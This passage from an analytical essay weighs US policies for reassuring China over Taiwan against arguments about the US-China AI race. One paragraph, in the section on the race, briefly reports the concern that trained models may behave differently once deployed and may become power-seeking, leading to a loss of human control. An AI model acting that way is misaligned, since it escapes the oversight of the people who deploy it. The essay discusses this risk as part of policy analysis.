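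Taiwan's leaders have a more personal version of the complaint. In April 2026 the deputy foreign minister, Francois Wu, said his government was most afraid of finding Taiwan "on the menu" when Trump met Xi, according to the Miami Herald's *Taiwan fears it'll be 'on the menu' at Xi's summit with Trump*. Asked whether Washington had promised to keep its wording on Taiwan, he said "Nothing is 100% sure." People familiar with the preparations added that Trump's aides did not know how the meeting would go. After the summit, President Lai insisted that Taiwan "will never be sacrificed or traded away", according to an AFP report carried by SpaceWar.

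Wu took comfort from the interests Taiwan shares with the United States, above all its semiconductors and its investments in America. The five measures could weaken the protection these interests provide, because under them American officials would stop describing Taiwan as a strategic asset. Taipei could reasonably think that this description is part of why the United States keeps supplying it with weapons.

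The fear of being "on the menu" is a fear of bargaining, though, and Washington can restate its policy without a bargain. Before the September summit, Tokyo wanted Trump to keep to the established language on Taiwan, a Japanese government source said in The Straits Times' *US allies fret over how Trump might play his Taiwan hand* (2026). Two senior lawmakers from Japan's ruling party feared that he would soften it to win Chinese purchases before the midterm elections. They were all asking for something very close to the second measure. Their objection to bargaining has more force against Wertheim's proposed communiqué, which would be a bargain about Taiwan even if Washington consulted Taipei throughout, and the most force against any deal that exchanges chips for Chinese restraint.

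Visible restraint could also make American resolve look weak to every ally in the region. Emma Chanlett-Avery of the Asia Society Policy Institute told Reuters that allies would find any sign of softness on Taiwan "quite alarming". Chatham House argued in May that the Beijing summit had made it harder for Washington to ask its allies for more. Washington wants South Korea to accept that American forces there should shift their focus towards China, and it has to renew an agreement with Japan on the cost of American bases by March 2027.

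Patrick Porter and Mazarr dispute this view of what allies want in *Countering China's Adventurism over Taiwan*, written around 2021. They cite the historian Iain Henry, who found that during the Taiwan crisis of 1954–55, American allies worried less about Washington's loyalty than about being dragged into a war. Porter and Mazarr expect this fear to be stronger now that China has nuclear weapons. But Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, said in 2025 that a conflict over Taiwan could draw in her country, so Tokyo may think its own safety is more at stake than it did in the 1950s. Also, Japan's complaints in 2026 were about wording and trade deals, so a military hotline or a rule on nuclear command would presumably trouble it much less.

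### Would any of this change Beijing's decision?

A sceptic could accept that the measures are harmless and still think they are irrelevant. On this view, China's leaders will attack Taiwan if they expect to win or if domestic politics requires it, and what Americans say about AI has little effect on either.

The military balance has changed for reasons that have nothing to do with assurance. Michael Swaine's paper for the Quincy Institute cites estimates by the research organisation RAND that gave American forces the advantage in seven of nine kinds of operation relevant to a Taiwan war in 1996, but in only three by 2017. Charles Glaser (2025), in *Considering a US-Supported Self-Defense Option for Taiwan*, adds that China might attack because peaceful unification is probably infeasible and Beijing will not wait forever. (Bonnie Glaser, who co-wrote the 2023 essay on assurance, is a different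 scholar.) Charles Glaser cites a 2022 survey of 64 experts on China, 44% of whom thought Beijing had a hard internal deadline of 2049. Swaine disagrees, since Xi and other leaders have said the date isn't firm. Swaine thinks they mention it mainly to impress a domestic audience.

Porter and Mazarr argue that attacking Taiwan would so obviously hurt China that Beijing would do it only if it had decided it had no choice, and would then be "essentially undeterrable". They therefore oppose a firmer American promise to fight. Their argument also gives some support to assurance, because it suggests that the time to act is earlier, while Chinese leaders still think they have a choice.

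The best reply to the sceptic is that fear of Taiwan's separation would influence Beijing through domestic politics because, as Swaine argues, American backing for separation would challenge the Communist Party's claim to defend China's territory. This reply supports the measures on Taiwan's status, but it gives much less support to restrained language about AI, unless Beijing comes to see an American lead in AI as a route to separation.

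Several kinds of evidence would help to test the sceptic's view:

- Taiwan's daily counts of Chinese aircraft and ships. Researchers could compare the weeks after a new chip rule or a major AI release with the weeks after an arms sale or a speech by Lai. If only the arms sales and speeches brought more activity, the case for linking AI to Taiwan would weaken. But the counts measure pressure, which Beijing can vary without changing its mind about war.
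- Chinese speeches and military writings intended for officials. A discussion of American AI next to a timetable for Taiwan would support Triolo's fear that the race could provoke an attack. Silence would count against it, though less strongly, because such papers may stay secret.
- Preparations for war, such as landing ships and stocks of fuel and grain. If these grew at the same pace through friendly and hostile years, assurance would seem to have little effect on China's readiness, whatever it did to its intentions.

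### Ruling out an American war

Swaine, Charles Glaser, and Porter and Mazarr start from the judgement that Taiwan matters to the United States, but not enough to require a war with a nuclear-armed power. For Swaine, much of what other people call assurance is only preparation for a larger change:

1. For several years Washington keeps strategic ambiguity. It says that it opposes any unilateral attempt by Taipei to gain independence, stops treating Taiwan as a strategic location to keep from China, and begins a dialogue with Beijing about red lines.
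2. Over the same period it reaffirms its treaties with Japan and South Korea. It sends Taiwan many more anti-ship and anti-aircraft missiles, on condition that Taipei meets targets for its own defence, and prepares severe sanctions in case China attacks.
3. Once allies and American politicians have largely accepted the change, the president announces in a major speech that the United States will not go to war with China to defend Taiwan. Ideally, Japan's prime minister gives a similar message.
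4. Washington presses Beijing to reduce its military activity and to offer Taiwan something better than "one country, two systems", the formula it used for Hong Kong. It also stops Taiwan from building nuclear weapons if the island panics.

Swaine sets no date for the speech, and in September 2025 he saw little evidence that the Trump administration could manage the preparations. He thinks an attack would remain unlikely after the speech, because war would wreck China's trade and Beijing would have more hope of a peaceful settlement.

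The obvious objection is that Swaine would give up much of the threat that makes an assurance work. In the earlier invented example, Beijing valued war at −60 and attacked once it put the chance of permanent separation above 0.6. Without American intervention, war might be worth only −35, and the threshold for attacking would fall to 0.35. Beijing put the chance at 0.5, so Swaine's speech would have to lower that by more than 0.15 just to prevent an attack. It might, since Taiwan would be more careful without American protection. But Swaine says that people in Taiwan increasingly reject any political association with China, which would keep Beijing's estimate high.

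Charles Glaser would make the same declaration, and he is franker about its costs. He wants Taiwan to adopt a "porcupine" defence, with large numbers of small mobile missiles, mines and drones that could survive China's first strikes. Even then he thinks its chances of defeating an invasion alone would probably be poor:

- China spends between 12 and 25 times as much on defence as Taiwan does.
- In one wargame study, American forces used about 5,000 long-range missiles in three to four weeks. Taiwan can make around 200 of its own anti-ship missiles a year and is buying 400 from the United States.
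- In another wargame, China took the island when the Americans stayed out, though it suffered large losses and needed more than two months. That game used the forces Taiwan expected to have in 2026, not a full porcupine defence.
- A porcupine defence would do little against a blockade.

He would probably deliver all the weapons before ending the American commitment, so that China would not be tempted to attack before they arrived. He prefers not to send more during a war, because China would have strong reasons to attack the supply ships. He also considers a bluff, in which Washington keeps its ambiguous promise but secretly plans to stay out, but rejects it because American forces would have to train as if they meant to fight, and the government might end up fooling itself.

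Glaser admits that his plan could make a war between the United States and China more likely if Washington changed its mind once the island was falling. If China has a 2% chance of attacking each year and the United States has a 75% chance of joining the war, the yearly risk of a US-China war is 1.5%. If the declaration cuts the chance of the United States joining to 25%, the yearly risk of a Chinese attack could triple to 6% before Americans faced a higher risk of war. People in Taiwan, however, would be worse off as soon as the risk of an attack rose above 2%.

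Porter and Mazarr want a course between these plans and a firm promise to fight. The United States would be "armourer, but not guarantor", and would keep the right to intervene. It would prepare other responses, such as rushing weapons to Taiwan in the weeks of warning before an invasion, much as it sent Israel more than 55,000 tons of supplies in 1973. The United States would also plan sanctions, and might warn that it would recognise Taiwan as an independent state if China attacked. That last threat fits Schelling's logic unusually well, because China would bring on the separation it fears only if it attacked. Porter and Mazarr also suggest deniable attacks on an invasion force, for example with small submarines that Taiwan would claim as its own, but this would do little to reassure Beijing.

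Critics of this middle course say a government that prepares so many alternatives to fighting seems to intend to stay out of a war. Porter and Mazarr answer that Washington could keep repeating its policy of ambiguity and station naval forces nearby. That would help deterrence, but Beijing would still have to plan for an American intervention, and the war Swaine wants to rule out would remain possible.

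### If the race itself is the mistake

In their October 2026 paper, Rendall and colleagues reject the AI race that the five measures would leave in place. They argue that both countries have a vital interest in avoiding a race to superintelligence. The United States might lose, and the race might cause a war, perhaps over Taiwan. Worst of all, people might lose control of the AI that the winner built. Of these dangers, the five measures mainly address war.

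The argument about control is that companies train a model by rewarding it for doing what they want, but largely do not know why the model behaves as it does, so it may behave differently once in use. A race leaves less time and money to find out. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, 40% saw at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043. These are only predictions, but they come from people in the field.

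Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is racing in AI because of how it talks and acts in public. One scholar they quote says that American sources created almost the entire story of a race. Rendall and colleagues fear that Washington could provoke the race it claims to be in. Their evidence is reasonable but incomplete, because China might talk and act much the same way in public if it had a secret project.

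Reassuring Beijing over Taiwan could serve as cover for racing ahead in AI. The danger of provoking China is one reason to develop AI more slowly, so a US government that believed it had calmed Beijing about Taiwan might speed up and leave less time for safety work. Beijing could also become suspicious of the reassurance, since a United States that wanted a decisive lead in AI would have good reason to offer it until it had that lead.

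Some defenders of competition answer that a lead makes AI safer. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in June 2024 that "a healthy lead" would let the United States slow down at the critical moment to get safety right, and then negotiate international rules from a position of strength. By this reasoning, reassurance would keep the peace until the United States could use its lead in this way. Rendall and colleagues reply that he assumes China would not attack first, and that an American government would choose to use its lead for safety. They see little sign that the Trump administration would. They add that an American monopoly on superintelligence could help a dictator at home.

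Defenders also argue, more modestly, that Washington can want the best AI without wanting to separate Taiwan from China, so it can honestly reassure Beijing about the island while the race continues. They add that if the race will go on whatever anyone advises, it is better to run it with less risk of war.

Reassurance is therefore a cover for the AI race only if it does not limit the race. Calmer speeches would not limit it, whereas easing chip controls would give up some of the American advantage. Rendall and colleagues suggest sharing research on AI safety, as the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Shared research would be harder to use as a cover, because China would keep it even if relations soured. It might also help Chinese companies build more useful models, which a supporter of the race would see as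 a drawback.

### Disputes of fact and of value

Better evidence could settle only part of these disagreements.

| Dispute | What evidence could show | What people would still have to weigh |
|---|---|---|
| Harding and supporters of assurance | Whether China reduces its pressure after a clear American promise | Whether to reassure a government that is still coercing its neighbour |
| Taipei and the supporters of a new communiqué | Whether Beijing keeps its half of a deal | How much say Taiwan's people should have in a deal that others make about them |
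| Charles Glaser and supporters of intervention | How well Taiwan could defend itself alone | How much extra danger to Taiwan would justify less danger to Americans |
| Rendall and colleagues and Aschenbrenner | Whether China is racing, and how often developers lose control of their models | How bad a Chinese lead would be compared with losing control of AI |

The claim that Taiwan is not a "vital interest" depends on both facts and values. Porter and Mazarr argue that bases on the island would extend the reach of China's weapons by about 320 kilometres, too little to be decisive, and military analysts can check that. But the claim also depends on how many American lives the self-government of 23 million people is worth, which analysts cannot calculate. Charles Glaser recognises that his own plan raises both kinds of question. He expects some people to support it only if Taiwan would have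 a good chance of defending itself alone, and others to support it even if that chance were poor, because they care more about avoiding a large war with China.

Anyone who values an American lead in AI has an extra reason to defend Taiwan, as long as the chips come from there. Semafor's *Taiwan defends US arms purchases* reports that some of Trump's advisers fear an invasion within five years could cut off the chips behind the American AI boom. Charles Glaser expects this reason to weaken, since the United States is forecast to make 20% to 30% of the most advanced chips by 2032. The democratic reasons for defending Taiwan would remain.

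People who agreed on every fact could also disagree about whether to race. Suppose racing would cut the chance of a Chinese lead from 50% to 20%, but raise the chance of losing control of AI from 5% to 10%. Racing is then the better choice for anyone who thinks a Chinese lead would be more than one sixth as bad as losing control. Someone who expects life under Chinese leadership to be tolerable, and thinks losing control could kill everyone, would choose not to race.
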